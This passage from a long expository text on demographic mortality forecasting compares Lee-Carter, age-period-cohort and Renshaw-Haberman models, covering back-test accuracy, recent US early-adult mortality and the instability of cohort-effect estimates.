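The age-period-cohort model was better at every horizon, and for men its advantage grew from 0.2 years to 2.4 years. It also predicted total deaths in the population much better, with an average error of 7.7% thirty years ahead, compared with 19.4% for Lee-Carter. Grossman and Wilson calculated these totals by combining the forecast death rates with actual births and migration, so that only errors in the mortality forecasts affected the results.

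Lee-Carter was still more accurate in some cases. For men, the 30-year forecast of life expectancy at birth from 1950 was off by 1.0 years with Lee-Carter and 3.0 years with the age-period-cohort model. For women, the forecast from 1990 was off by 1.7 and 2.7 years respectively. The test periods also overlap, so these five forecasts amount to fewer than five independent tests.

Which model forecasts better also depends on how error is measured. One year ahead, the age-period-cohort model predicted life expectancy at 65 better than Lee-Carter did, but its average absolute error in men's death rates across all ages was slightly larger. Errors at neighbouring ages can cancel out in life expectancy but not in an average of absolute errors.

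Grossman and Wilson suggest that cohort effects may explain the strong long-range results. But a cohort term did not guarantee a good forecast. Plat's model also has one, and its average error in total deaths after 30 years was 22.9%, worse than Lee-Carter's, though much of that error probably came from women aged 22 to 58, for whom the model did badly.

Another possible reason is that men's mortality in Australia changed direction. Male life expectancy at birth fell slightly between 1960 and 1970, from 67.95 to 67.43 years, and then rose by about three years a decade until 2010. A forecaster who extended the average past trend from 1970 would have missed most of this rise. For men's life expectancy at 65, the 30-year Lee-Carter forecast from 1970 was wrong by 4.8 years and the age-period-cohort forecast by 2.4. As with lung cancer, a cohort term can help at such a turning point if younger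 generations already have lower death rates, but these tests don't show whether that happened here.

### Where cohort patterns are strong

If cohort terms work by capturing real differences between generations, they should help most in countries where those differences are largest. The 30-year forecasts in Shang and Haberman's study partly support this. The table shows percentage errors for ages 60 and over from the models fitted to all ages.

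| Country | Lee-Carter, men | Age-period-cohort, men | Lee-Carter, women | Age-period-cohort, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 52.4 | 35.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Italy | 64.4 | 32.1 | 18.6 | 15.1 |
| United States | 24.1 | 21.6 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Japan | 12.3 | 39.5 | 22.8 | 52.5 |

In England and Wales and in Italy, where Fung and colleagues had found strong cohort patterns, the age-period-cohort model was more accurate for both sexes. In the United States, where they had found weak cohort patterns, it was slightly more accurate for men and much less accurate for women.

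The age-period-cohort model did far worse than Lee-Carter in Japan, even though Japan was one of the two countries with relatively strong cohort effects in the comparison that Lam and Wang cite. A strong cohort effect in past data improves a forecast only if the model estimates it well for the generations being forecast.

Across the 19 countries, the age-period-cohort model had a smaller error than Lee-Carter for men in 16 and for women in nine. This gap is also larger than differences in cohort patterns would suggest, because Fung and colleagues found much the same patterns in both sexes. Lee-Carter's errors averaged 54% for men and 19% for women, so another model had more room to improve on it for men.

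Even in England and Wales, a cohort term does not always improve forecasts. Grossman and Wilson summarise a 2010 study in which Kevin Dowd and colleagues compared models for men aged 60 to 89. Five models performed similarly, including Lee-Carter, the age-period-cohort model and the Cairns-Blake-Dowd model. The Renshaw-Haberman model was less reliable, a problem covered in a later section.

### Which ages the model has seen

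A model fitted only to older ages has no data on most of the people who will be old in thirty years, even though they are already alive. In Shang and Haberman's study, the 30-year forecast for England and Wales ran from 1986 to 2016. People aged 60 to 89 in 2016 were 30 to 59 in 1986, so a model fitted to ages 60 and over had no data on them and had to extrapolate their cohort effects. A model fitted to all ages had decades of data on each of these birth years.

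For women in England and Wales, the age-period-cohort model forecast much better than Lee-Carter when both were fitted to all ages, but much worse when both were fitted only to ages 60 and over. Its error rose from 9.6% to 34.1%, while Lee-Carter's rose only from 17.2% to 19.4%.

Fung and colleagues saw a related problem in their forecasts. Their youngest cohort, born in 1945, was 65 in the last year of data. In the forecasts for England and Wales and for Italy, the mortality trend changed abruptly when later generations reached a given age, in 2020 for age 75 and in 2025 for age 80. The change came from how the team extended the cohort effects, not from anything in the data. They used a process that moves gradually towards a fixed average, so it need not continue the recent trend.

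Using all ages can also increase the error. For Japanese women, the age-period-cohort model's error was 52.5% with all ages and 19.8% with ages 60 and over, the reverse of the English pattern. Hunt and Blake's warning about childhood data may explain this. The all-age data covered people born in 1956 only up to age 30, so the model estimated their cohort effect from deaths in childhood and youth. If those deaths had fallen unusually fast in Japan, the model would have projected the same advantage into old age.

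The usefulness of a cohort term also depends on age. In the Australian tests, the age-period-cohort model was rarely the most accurate at any age for forecasts 10 or 20 years ahead, and it did not do particularly well at younger ages. For forecasts 30 years ahead, it did very well from age 50 up. People who were 50 by then had been 20 in the jump-off year, and older people had been observed for longer. Early adulthood is a harder case, covered in the next section.

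### Can a flexible age-period model replace the cohort term?

Some apparent cohort effects might exist only because the Lee-Carter model is too rigid. It has one period effect, with a fixed pattern of responses by age, so it can't describe an improvement that moves from one age group to another over time. A model that lets trends change freely across both age and time might capture the golden generations without using birth year.

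Li, O'Hare and Vahid (2017), in *A flexible functional form approach to mortality modeling*, tested this idea on men in several developed countries. They described mortality as a smooth surface over age and calendar year, built from Legendre polynomials. These are a standard set of curves, of which the first three are

P_0(u) = 1, P_1(u) = u, P_2(u) = (3u² − 1)/2

with u running from −1 to 1. The modeller rescales age and year to this range, multiplies each age curve by each year curve, and adds up the products with suitable weights:

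log rate = sum over i and j of w_ij · P_i(age) · P_j(year)

The curves are orthogonal (they overlap as little as possible), so the modeller can add a more complicated curve without changing the weights already estimated by much. Different countries can have surfaces of different complexity.

A mortality surface built from products of age curves and time curves can contain a cohort effect. For example, if t is the year and x is age, a quadratic effect of birth year, (t − x)², expands into t² − 2xt + x², and each term is a product of a curve in age and a curve in time. With enough terms, the modeller can approximate any smooth cohort pattern this way. A pattern confined to one or two birth years, like the band around 1920 in England and Wales, is much harder to reproduce because it would take very high powers, which tend to produce waves elsewhere on the surface. For such patterns the modeller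 can add cohort dummies, separate parameters that apply only to people born in particular years.

Li and colleagues found that additional cohort dummies are still needed for some countries. They also found that their model fitted about as well as established ones with far fewer parameters, and that it improved the overall accuracy of forecasts five years ahead.

This is good evidence that a model without a cohort term can capture much of what the term would. It is weaker evidence about long forecasts, where it matters more that a generation's advantage stays with it as it ages. In the quadratic example, the pattern follows a generation only as long as the weights on t², xt and x² keep the proportions 1, −2 and 1, which a cohort term imposes and an age-period surface does not. High powers of time can also grow quickly beyond the range of the data, the danger Booth and Tickle described.

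A Gaussian process is another way to build a flexible surface. It assumes that death rates at neighbouring ages and years are similar, and far from the data its forecast returns to a simple underlying trend. *Gaussian Process Models for Mortality Rates and Improvement Factors* (2016) compares a Gaussian process with an age-period-cohort model for ages 50 to 84, using data from 1994 to 2009 and projections to 2040. Across three combinations of country and sex, the two models sometimes agreed and sometimes differed, and neither consistently projected faster improvement. The choice of model can therefore change the forecast, but most of the forecast years were still in the future in 2016, so the comparison could not show which model was right.

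Shang and Haberman's results also suggest that cohort models have a smaller advantage over a better benchmark. One year ahead, a two-component Lee-Carter model fitted to women aged 60 and over had an error of 4.9%, compared with 4.8% for Plat's model. For men, the errors were 6.1% and 5.0%. Thirty years ahead, in models fitted to men of all ages, adding the second component lowered the average error from 59.8% to 54.5% when both Lee-Carter models assumed normal errors. The age-period-cohort model's error was 37.0%, so the second component closed less than a quarter of the gap.

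In Australia, the method closest in accuracy to the age-period-cohort model was one without a cohort term. It extends the trend in the log death rate separately at each age, choosing the fitting period for each age, smoothing the trends across ages, and preventing implausible results such as lower mortality for men than for women. In forecasts of women's life expectancy at birth 30 years ahead, the age-period-cohort model had an average error of 1.7 years, compared with 1.8 for this method and 2.6 for Lee-Carter, so most of the cohort model's apparent advantage was over Lee-Carter. For men, its average error was 1.9 years, compared with 3.5 for this method and 4.6 for Lee-Carter, so it was much more accurate than both.

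Grossman and Wilson also averaged the forecasts from Lee-Carter, the age-period-cohort model and Plat's model. For women's life expectancy at 65, the averaged forecast was off by 0.7 years after 30 years, less than any of the three models alone. For men, it was off by 2.6 years, well above the age-period-cohort model's 1.5, because the other two models had large errors.

### Life expectancy for whole generations

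A forecast can also follow generations without adding a cohort term to Lee-Carter. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six methods to forecast the average length of life of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 high-income countries. Four were period-based methods, which forecast death rates by calendar year. The researchers then followed each generation along a diagonal of the table of rates by age and year. The other two methods were cohort-based and modelled each generation's mortality directly.

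Among women born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. All six methods predicted slower gains for later generations. The next table shows the forecasts and the results of back-testing five of the methods against the known life expectancies of the 1919 to 1938 cohorts.

| Method | Type | Forecast gain per birth year, leading country | Back-test error, leading country (years) | Back-test error, median country (years) |
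|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STAD, based on ages at death | Cohort | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Linear Lee-Carter | Cohort | 0.22 | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| CP-splines, a smooth surface with constraints | Period | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| Lee-Carter | Period | 0.27 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| Compositional data analysis | Period | 0.24 | 2.06 | 0.98 |
| United Nations 2024 projections | Period | 0.23 | – | – |

All the methods forecast that life expectancy gains would slow, by 37% to 52% in the leading country. One of the two cohort-based methods gave the lowest forecast and the other gave the second highest, so the cohort methods were not consistently higher or lower than the period methods. The lowest and highest forecasts differ by 0.07 years per birth year, which adds up to about four years of life by the 2000 cohort.

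Their agreement about the slowdown is also limited evidence that the forecasts are right, because much of the slowdown came from ages that didn't need forecasting. In Switzerland, 54% of it came from ages under 5 and 16% from ages 5 to 20. Every cohort had already passed through these ages, so all the methods used the same observed death rates for them. Past generations gained many years because far fewer children died, and later ones have little left to gain at those ages. Even when Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast pace of mortality decline, the average Swiss gain rose only from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for the 1900 to 1938 cohorts.

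In the back-test, the two cohort-based methods had the smallest errors for the median country. For the leading country, CP-splines was the most accurate by a clear margin, despite being period-based, and ordinary Lee-Carter was the least accurate. The cohort version of Lee-Carter beat the ordinary one on both measures. The forecasts covered only 20 neighbouring birth years, and the uncertainty around C-STAD's results was very large. Still, the ranking resembles the Australian one, in that using birth year improved on Lee-Carter but a carefully constrained model of age and calendar time could sometimes do as well or better.

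## Can birth-year trends forecast deaths in early adulthood?

Cohort terms are hard to use in forecasting deaths in early adulthood (ages 25 to 44) because few people die at these ages and the causes of death can change within a year or two. Some researchers nevertheless think the recent rise in young Americans' mortality reflects lasting harm to whole generations. If they are right, people now in their thirties will still have a higher risk of death in middle age, and a forecast without a cohort term will miss it.

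### The American record since 2011

Wrigley-Field, Raquib and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality Trends Among Early Adults in the United States, 1999-2023*, analysed 3.4 million deaths at ages 25 to 44. They fitted time-series models to death rates from 1999 to 2010 to estimate what later mortality would have been if those trends had continued. The actual rate was 35% above this estimate in 2019 and 70% above it in 2023. The excess was 42 deaths per 100,000 people in 2019, 116 in 2021 during the pandemic, and 79 in 2023.

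Mortality in 2023 was about 70% above the projected rate, but it had risen much less than that, because the projection was falling. *Mortality Trends Among Early Adults in Germany, 2011 to 2023* (Kuhbandner and Reitzner, 2025) gives the American rate as 149.5 per 100,000 in 2011, 162.2 in 2019 and 192.2 in 2023, a rise of 29% in twelve years. The projected rate for 2023 was about 113, but this is very uncertain. There were 172,785 deaths that year, and the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 67,000 to 136,000, so mortality could have been from 27% to 157% above trend.

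The projection amounts to a forecast with a jump-off year of 2010 and no cohort term. It failed badly, but that doesn't show whether a cohort term would have helped.

| Cause of death, ages 25–44, 2023 | Actual ÷ expected deaths | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Drug poisoning | 1.84 | 31.8% |
| Other natural causes | 3.25 | 16.0% |
| Transport | 2.75 | 14.1% |
| Alcohol | 2.58 | 8.5% |
| Homicide | 2.29 | 8.2% |
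| Circulatory disease | 1.31 | 6.7% |
| Cancer | 1.29 | 4.8% |
| Suicide | 1.26 | 4.6% |
| Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic disease | 1.36 | 2.5% |

In Boston University School of Public Health's *Young Adults Are Dying Earlier Than Expected* (2025), Elizabeth Wrigley-Field said the team had not expected so many different causes of death to grow. But the estimates for single causes are rough. For homicide, circulatory disease, cancer and the "other natural" group, the interval around the excess includes zero.

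Mortality has since fallen quickly. The next table shows deaths per 100,000 people. The 2023 and 2024 figures are from *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), and the provisional 2025 figures are from *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026).

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 148.1 | 124.5 | 111.1 | −25% |
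| 35–44 | 237.3 | 213.9 | 204.4 | −14% |
| 45–54 | 411.8 | 386.9 | 380.7 | −8% |

The combined rate for the first two groups, ages 25 to 44, was about 157 in 2025, slightly below the 2019 rate and 5% above the 2011 rate. If the projected trend kept falling after 2023 as fast as it did from 2019 to 2023, mortality in 2025 was still a little over 40% above that trend. The final 2025 rate may be somewhat higher, because deaths from injuries, including overdoses, tend to be reported late.

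In *The US life expectancy rebound*, Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues (2026) caution against reading the recovery as a turnaround. Across all ages, death rates from most causes had only returned to roughly their 2019 levels by 2024. Drug deaths, for example, rose from 22.8 per 100,000 in 2019 to 33.7 in 2022, then fell to 24.0 by 2024. The researchers warn that this fall, which coincided with a shrinking supply of the synthetic opioid fentanyl, may not last.

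### Evidence for a cohort effect

*Insights into US life expectancy stagnation from birth cohort mortality dynamics* (Abrams, Bramajo and colleagues, 2026) used Lexis diagrams to follow American death rates from 1979 to 2023. Mortality generally improved from one generation to the next among people born before the 1950s and generally worsened among those born after. For people born after 1970, it worsened in young and middle adulthood for all three major groups of causes: cardiovascular disease, cancer, and external causes such as overdoses and homicide.

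That breadth is the best argument for a cohort effect, because the spread of fentanyl can't explain more deaths from colon cancer. In a University of Texas Medical Branch release (UTMB, 2026), Leah Abrams, the first author, singled out people born from about 1970 to 1985. Neil Mehta, the senior author, said in the same release that the poor record of those born after 1970 suggests they will hold back life expectancy as they age.

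People aged 25 to 44 in 2025 were born between 1981 and 2000, but the study's data stop with people born in the 1980s. The study therefore provides little evidence about the younger half of today's young adults.

A second study found a much sharper generational break, but among older people. In *The Signature of a Mid-century Cohort Malaise*, Arenberg, Reynolds and Stripling linked the 2000 census to Social Security death records for more than 200 million Americans. They calculated the chance that a person who reached 61 would die before 66, by month of birth. This chance fell steadily for people born from 1940 to 1946, but abruptly stopped falling with those born around August 1947. For men born later, mortality rose.

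The break appeared among Black and White Americans, in both sexes and in every region, but not among immigrants. No other rich country had a break as sudden, although Canada, Britain and Australia had milder ones.

To check that this was a cohort effect, Arenberg and colleagues looked at when the trend broke at each age. A period effect should break the trend at every age in the same year. Instead, it broke at age 59 in 2006, at 60 in 2007, and so on up to age 67, following the 1947 cohort along its diagonal. (A model that smooths across birth years would blur so sudden a break, a problem for a later section.)

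At ages 25 to 44, however, Arenberg and colleagues found no clear break. The 1947 cohort passed through those ages between 1972 and 1991, and they suggest that period factors such as the HIV epidemic may have dominated mortality then. Reynolds found in other work that education and earnings also broke from their trends around those birth years, so the disadvantage may have existed early without showing in death rates.

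In 1991 the 1947 cohort was 44, and forecasters had its full record of early-adult mortality. Those death rates gave no clear sign of what would happen to the same people around age 60. This cohort effect, one of the best documented in American mortality, would also have been of little use for forecasting deaths in early adulthood.

### Evidence for period effects

Abrams and colleagues also found a strong period effect. From about 2010, mortality worsened for nearly every adult generation, mainly because of cardiovascular disease. They conclude that the two effects together held back life expectancy.

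Earlier shocks to young-adult mortality were also tied to particular years. According to a Gulf Today column that traces death rates by age back to 1900, road deaths helped push up mortality among adults under 55 in the 1960s, and HIV raised it at ages 25 to 44 in the 1980s and early 1990s. Overdoses drove the most recent increase. The death rate from accidental poisoning at ages 25 to 44 rose from 8.8 per 100,000 in 1999 to 36.8 in 2019 and 49.4 in 2020, according to *Trends in accidental poisoning and exposure to noxious substances involving drugs, medicaments*. That final rise, of a third in one year, is much too fast to come from one generation gradually replacing another.

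The recent decline was also too fast for birth year alone to explain. A 30-year-old in 2025 was born two years later than a 30-year-old in 2023. If only age and birth year mattered, each birth year would need a risk about 13% lower than the one before for mortality at ages 25 to 34 to fall by 25% in two years. If the fall was similar at each age within the group, people born in 1999 would have less than a quarter of the risk of people born in 1989, which isn't credible. Most of the decline must have come from something that changed between 2023 and 2025.

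The Gulf Today column suggests that there may also be a generational effect, because Generation Z is entering adulthood with lower death rates than millennials did. But the two generations reached adulthood in different years, so the comparison can't separate the effect of birth year from that of calendar year.

Heart disease fits the period account less well. *Temporal Trends and Demographic Disparities in Mortality Due to Coronary Artery Disease* covers deaths involving coronary disease and high blood pressure. The death rate at ages 25 to 44 rose by an average of 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2024. After 2021, the rate fell by about 4% a year among people aged 45 and over, but by only 1% a year at ages 25 to 44, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Young adults may have more heart disease than earlier generations did, but three years of data are too few to tell.

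### How a shock to young adults can pass for a cohort effect

In the age-period-cohort model, the period effect k_t shifts the log death rate by the same amount at every age. If overdoses kill many 30-year-olds and few 70-year-olds, k_t can't describe the change properly, and the fitting procedure can use the cohort effects to describe it instead.

This artificial example has no real cohort effects. The data cover ages 25 to 84 from 1991 to 2025. Death rates at each age are constant until 2011, and from then on a shock raises them by 30% at ages 25 to 44 only. The next table shows how much of each generation's record the shock affects.

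| Year of birth | Ages observed | Years observed | Years inside the shock | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 25–59 | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| 1971 | 25–54 | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| 1976 | 25–49 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| 1981 | 25–44 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 1986 | 25–39 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 1991 | 25–34 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Everyone born from 1986 on is observed only during the shock, so a cohort effect of log(1.3), or about 0.26, reproduces their death rates exactly. For those born between 1967 and 1985, a smaller cohort effect fits part of the pattern. The age and period effects would absorb some of the shock, so the estimates would not match these values exactly, but the fitted model would probably show higher mortality for each successive generation born after 1966.

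That is close to what researchers see in the real data. Poor all-cause mortality among people born after 1970 is therefore not enough to establish a lasting cohort effect, because many of them were young adults when the shock came. Abrams and colleagues did not necessarily mistake a shock for a cohort effect, since they used diagrams instead of this model and found worsening mortality from both cancer and overdoses.

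HIV could have had the same effect on a model fitted in the 1990s. People aged 25 to 44 at some point between 1985 and 1995 were born between 1941 and 1970, and the model could have treated them as frail generations. Hunt and Blake (2014) warn in *A General Procedure for Constructing Mortality Models* that a poorly specified model can attribute period effects to cohorts in this way and then make implausible projections.

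Lee-Carter can make a different error when young adults' death rates rise during the fitting period. Its single index k_t usually falls over time, because mortality has fallen at most ages, so the estimated b_x at young adult ages can turn negative. The forecast then extends the rise indefinitely. If k_t fell by 2 a year and b_x were −0.01 at age 30, the death rate at 30 would be 35% higher after fifteen years. A forecaster can avoid both errors by adding a second period effect that acts mainly on young adults, but must then decide whether that effect will continue, fade or reverse.

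### What each explanation predicts for middle age

People who were 35 to 44 in 2025 will be 45 to 54 in 2035. To see what is at stake, suppose that mortality at 25 to 44 was 30% above normal in 2025, that mortality at 45 to 54 was normal, and that normal rates stay constant. Using the official 2025 rates as the starting point, the forecasts per 100,000 are:

| Explanation of the excess | Ages 35–44 in 2035 | Ages 45–54 in 2035 |
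|---|---|---|
| Shock to young adults, which ends | 157 | 381 |
| Shock to young adults, which continues | 204 | 381 |
| Cohort effect | 204 | 495 |

A continuing shock and a cohort effect give the same forecast for ages 35 to 44, so an accurate forecast at those ages would not show which explanation was right. At ages 45 to 54, the two forecasts differ by 114 deaths per 100,000, or roughly 50,000 deaths a year in a group of about 45 million people.

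The cohort forecast is probably too high even if some of the harm is lasting, because much of the excess comes from causes that are unlikely to keep death rates high in middle age. Transport deaths and homicide made up 22% of the excess in 2023, and a decade of high road deaths does little to raise the survivors' risk at 50. Alcohol, circulatory disease, cancer, metabolic disease and digestive disease, which are more likely to reflect accumulated damage, made up 24%. Drug poisoning is harder to classify because addiction can last for decades, but the number of deaths it causes also depends on which drugs are being sold that year.

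The main causes of death also change with age. CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024* ranks unintentional injuries, which include most overdoses, first at ages 25 to 34 (40% of deaths) and 35 to 44 (30%). At 45 to 54, cancer and heart disease are the top two causes and together account for 39% of deaths. If a generation carried a 30% excess from only these two diseases into that age range, its total mortality would be about 12% above normal. The forecast would then be about 426 per 100,000, much nearer to 381 than to 495.

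A forecaster who suspects lasting harm would therefore do better to model each cause of death separately than to fit one cohort term to deaths from all causes. The models for heart disease and cancer would include a cohort term, but the model for road deaths would not.

### How quickly a forecast runs out of observed cohorts

Even a real cohort effect is useful only for generations that the forecaster has observed. Suppose that a forecaster fits a model to ages 20 to 44 and projects it for 15 years. The forecast has 25 × 15 = 375 age-year cells. New cohorts fill one of the 25 ages in the first year and one more in each later year, so the total is

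1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 cells

or 32% of the forecast. In the fifteenth year, new cohorts fill 15 of the 25 ages, everything from 20 to 34.

More generally, with n ages and a horizon of H years, where H is no greater than n, new cohorts make up (H + 1) ÷ (2n) of the cells. For ages 25 to 89 and the same 15 years, the share is only 12%.

Of the remaining 255 cells, 135 belong to cohorts with only one to nine years of data, and 120 belong to cohorts with at least ten. People aged 35 in the fifteenth forecast year were 20 in the jump-off year, so the model has a single observation of their cohort. For those aged 44, it has ten observations, all from their twenties.

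Deaths from mesothelioma, by contrast, are rare in early adulthood and most common from the mid-sixties to the late seventies. A man who dies of it at 70, fifteen years into a forecast, was 55 in the jump-off year. By then his exposure to asbestos was usually long past, and enough of his generation were dying of the disease to measure. But a 40-year-old in the fifteenth year of an early-adult forecast was 25 in the jump-off year, and most of the events that determine the risk of dying at 40 were still to come.

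A forecaster can lengthen the records by including childhood. O'Hare and Li (2012), in *Explaining young mortality*, found that existing models gave unsatisfactory results when extended to ages 5 to 89, because the models could not follow the irregular shape of mortality at young ages. They modified a four-factor model to fit this shape better and reported good forecasts for seven developed countries. These results are encouraging for forecasts at young ages, but they don't show how much the model's cohort term contributed.

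### Direct tests

Few tests of cohort models focus on early adulthood. Zhang and Zhao (2017), in *Analysis on Cohort Effects in view of Differential Geometry and its Applications*, forecast American mortality at ages 20 to 50 for 2010 and 2011. They treated the table of death rates as a curved surface and measured, for each birth year, the difference between its curvature along the cohort's diagonal and its curvature across it. A large difference means a generation stands out from its neighbours. They subtracted a rescaled version of this difference from the data, fitted Lee-Carter to what remained, and compared the forecasts with those of an age-period-cohort model fitted in two ways.

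There was no clear difference between the forecasts, and the results for Britain and Canada were similar. The age-period-cohort model did better for Japan, which the study attributes to a smaller data set.

This is very weak evidence about whether a cohort term helps. Both methods adjust for cohort effects, so neither shows what happens without an adjustment. Zhang and Zhao judged the forecasts from graphs and gave no error scores. Two years is also too short for a lasting difference between generations to matter much.

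The ages they chose make a difference even less likely. The American generations that stood out in their index were born in 1933–1941 and 1948–1953, and the youngest were 57 in 2010. Zhang and Zhao also advise against measuring cohort effects for people born after about 1970, because the records for these cohorts are too short. By that standard, the index was unreliable for about two-thirds of the ages in their test.

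The broader tests in earlier sections don't favour a cohort term at these ages either. In the Australian tests, for example, the age-period-cohort model's good results came mainly from older ages.

Kuhbandner and Reitzner extrapolated Germany's 2000–2010 mortality trend at ages 25 to 44 without a cohort term. They found no excess over the projection through 2019, and mortality in 2023 was only 5% above it, so a cohort term could hardly have improved the forecast. In the United States, mortality in 2023 was 70% above a broadly similar projection. The ordinary forecast failed there because, unlike in Germany, a large shock hit young adults before the pandemic. A cohort term fitted in 2010 would have contained little information about drugs that had not yet reached the market.

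A decisive test would compare two models that differ only in the cohort term, as Wong and Valdez did for all ages, and score ages 25 to 44 separately. It should also separate observed cohorts from new ones, since a cohort term could improve forecasts for observed cohorts but worsen them for new ones. The forecast horizon should be at least ten years, so that people measured at ages 25 to 34 can reach 35 to 44.

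The test also needs several jump-off years because, with only one, the timing of a single shock could decide the result. Around 1995, HIV was still killing many young Americans, and effective treatment would soon arrive. A model that treated the epidemic as a cohort effect would have forecast too many deaths as these people aged. A jump-off year of 2010 would show whether cohort effects could have predicted the later rise. The comparison should also include an age-period model with a separate period effect for young adults. Otherwise, a cohort term might improve forecasts only because it can fit a period shock.

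Other countries and individual states could provide more cases. *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* (Holford, McKay and colleagues, 2025) found that life expectancy changed little across generations born from 1900 to 2000 in the South, especially for women, but improved substantially in several western and northeastern states. If cohort terms capture lasting differences between generations, a model that includes them should forecast these diverging trends better than one that doesn't.

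The strongest evidence will come from ages 45 to 54, where the two explanations lead to different forecasts. People who were 35 to 44 in 2025 began turning 45 in 2026.

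## Does a cohort term make forecasts more stable, and how can this be checked?

A cohort term should in principle make forecasts more stable, because the forecaster doesn't have to revise them each time an unusually healthy generation moves into older ages. But estimates from the best-known cohort model, Renshaw-Haberman, have often jumped when modellers added or dropped a few years of data.

### Stability and accuracy

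Stability can be measured by forecasting a fixed target, such as the death rate at age 70 in 2030, from successive jump-off years. Suppose the true rate turns out to be 13 per 1,000. One forecaster predicts 18 every year from 2010 to 2015, while another predicts 18, 17, 16, 15, 14 and 13.5. The first forecast is perfectly stable but 38% too high, whereas the second changes by up to 7% a year but ends within 4% of the true rate.

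The second forecaster's revisions all go down, as those to the British mesothelioma peak did. This consistent direction suggests that the model is missing a lasting change, whereas revisions that go up and down without a pattern more likely come from noisy estimates.

*Modelling and management of longevity risk* argues that a model should lead to robust recommendations that its users can trust. By that standard, unstable cohort effects matter only if they change results such as life expectancies or annuity values. Many tests of the Renshaw-Haberman model examine only the stability of its parameter estimates, not of these results.

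### The record of the Renshaw-Haberman model

In *On age-period-cohort parametric mortality rate projections*, Haberman and Renshaw (2009) tested a model that adds a cohort term, w_x g_c, to Lee-Carter's a_x + b_x k_t. Using data for men in England and Wales, they compared life expectancies and annuity values at pension ages with and without the cohort term. They refitted both models to data that started in 1961 and ended in every second year from 1997 to 2007.

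At ages 60 to 89, the estimates changed fairly little between refits. At ages 0 to 89, the cohort index and the peak of w_x both shrank by roughly half between the refit ending in 2003 and the one ending in 2007. In the ordinary Lee-Carter model, b_x kept almost the same range across the refits. Haberman and Renshaw then fixed the cohort model's b_x at its 1961–2004 pattern, and the refits up to 2005, 2006 and 2007 gave nearly identical curves. Part of that stability is automatic, because new data could no longer change b_x.

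*Robustness and convergence in the Lee–Carter model with cohort effects* (Hunt and Villegas, 2015; also a chapter of Villegas Ramírez, 2015) reports that other teams had more trouble with the Renshaw-Haberman model. The Continuous Mortality Investigation could not get it to converge on some subsets of its data. In 2010, Kevin Dowd and colleagues found that its forecasts were unstable from one sample to the next and sometimes highly implausible. In 2011, Andrew Cairns and colleagues assessed six stochastic models, which give a range of possible futures with probabilities, and checked whether their forecasts stayed stable when the fitting period changed. The Renshaw-Haberman model was slow to fit, and its estimates occasionally jumped to a quite different set of values when the team added a year of data.

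Haberman and Renshaw replied that the critics had used a different fitting procedure. Theirs first sets a_x to the average log death rate at each age, then estimates the other parameters. Hunt and Villegas found problems with this procedure too. It also sets k_t to zero in the first year, and the choice of year should not affect the fit. But when Hunt and Villegas set k_t to zero in the last year instead, the log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) fell from −22,764 to −23,071.

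Dropping that constraint made things worse. With data for 1961 to 2007, w_x was close to zero below age 35, while the cohort index for recent birth years was in the thousands. Their product was modest, so the model fitted the past plausibly. But when those people turned 35, the forecaster would multiply the same large index by a w_x of ordinary size, and the result would outweigh everything else in the forecast.

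### Why the estimates move

#### Short diagonals

A cohort term adds many parameters. For a table of 30 ages and 44 years, Lee-Carter has 102 parameters, the plain age-period-cohort model has 144 and Renshaw-Haberman has 203 (Sweeting and Zhao, 2016, *A Piecewise Linear Cohort Extension to the Cairns-Blake-Dowd Model*).

Each cohort effect depends on its own diagonal, and the diagonals in the corners of the Lexis diagram are short. Suppose that we know the age and period effects, and that random variation gives the log death rate in each cell a standard deviation of σ. After n years, the estimated cohort effect is an average of n observations, and one more year typically moves it by

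σ ÷ √(n(n + 1))

If σ is 5%, which is about right for a cell with 400 deaths, another year of data typically moves the estimated cohort effect by 3.5% when the estimate rests on one year of data, 0.5% when it rests on ten and 0.2% when it rests on thirty. The forecaster then applies the revised effect to every later age of that cohort.

Modellers often leave out the shortest diagonals for this reason. Sweeting and Zhao exclude cohorts with fewer than five observations, and Haberman and Renshaw give no weight to the five youngest. This makes the estimates more stable, but the excluded cohorts must then be treated as new ones. The data must also start at younger ages to cover a given cohort. People aged 65 in 2020 were 48 in 2003, so with a 2003 jump-off year and five cohorts left out, Haberman and Renshaw needed data from age 43 to cover them.

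Longevitas, an actuarial software firm, also recommends giving short diagonals less weight in the constraint on the cohort effects. Hunt and Villegas found that this made very little difference for the Renshaw-Haberman model.

#### A nearly flat likelihood

The fitting program searches for the parameters that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded deaths under the model. Cairns and colleagues suspected in 2009 that very different parameter values in the Renshaw-Haberman model give almost the same likelihood, and Hunt and Villegas showed why.

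To follow the argument in its simplest form, set w_x to 1 and count ages and years from the middle of their ranges. Write the period effect as a straight line plus departures from it:

k_t = K·t + δ_t

Now choose any small number e. Add e·c to the cohort effects, add e·x to the age effects and subtract e/K from every b_x. Because c + x = t, the log rate changes by

e·c + e·x − (e/K)·k_t = −(e/K)·δ_t

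If k_t were exactly straight, δ_t would be zero and no fitted rate would change. When k_t is nearly straight, the fitted rates change only slightly, so the identification problem remains in approximate form. Suppose k_t has fallen by 2 a year and typically lies 4 away from its trend line. With e = 0.01, the cohort effects of people born a century apart change by a factor of 2.7 relative to each other, but a typical fitted death rate changes by only 2%.

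For men in England and Wales, a straight line explains over 98% of the variation in k_t, so widely different parameter values fit the data almost equally well. Hunt and Villegas started the fitting program from five sets of values that fitted equally well in the plain age-period-cohort model. It stopped at five different solutions, with log-likelihoods between −22,025 and −21,985 and clearly different slopes in the cohort effects.

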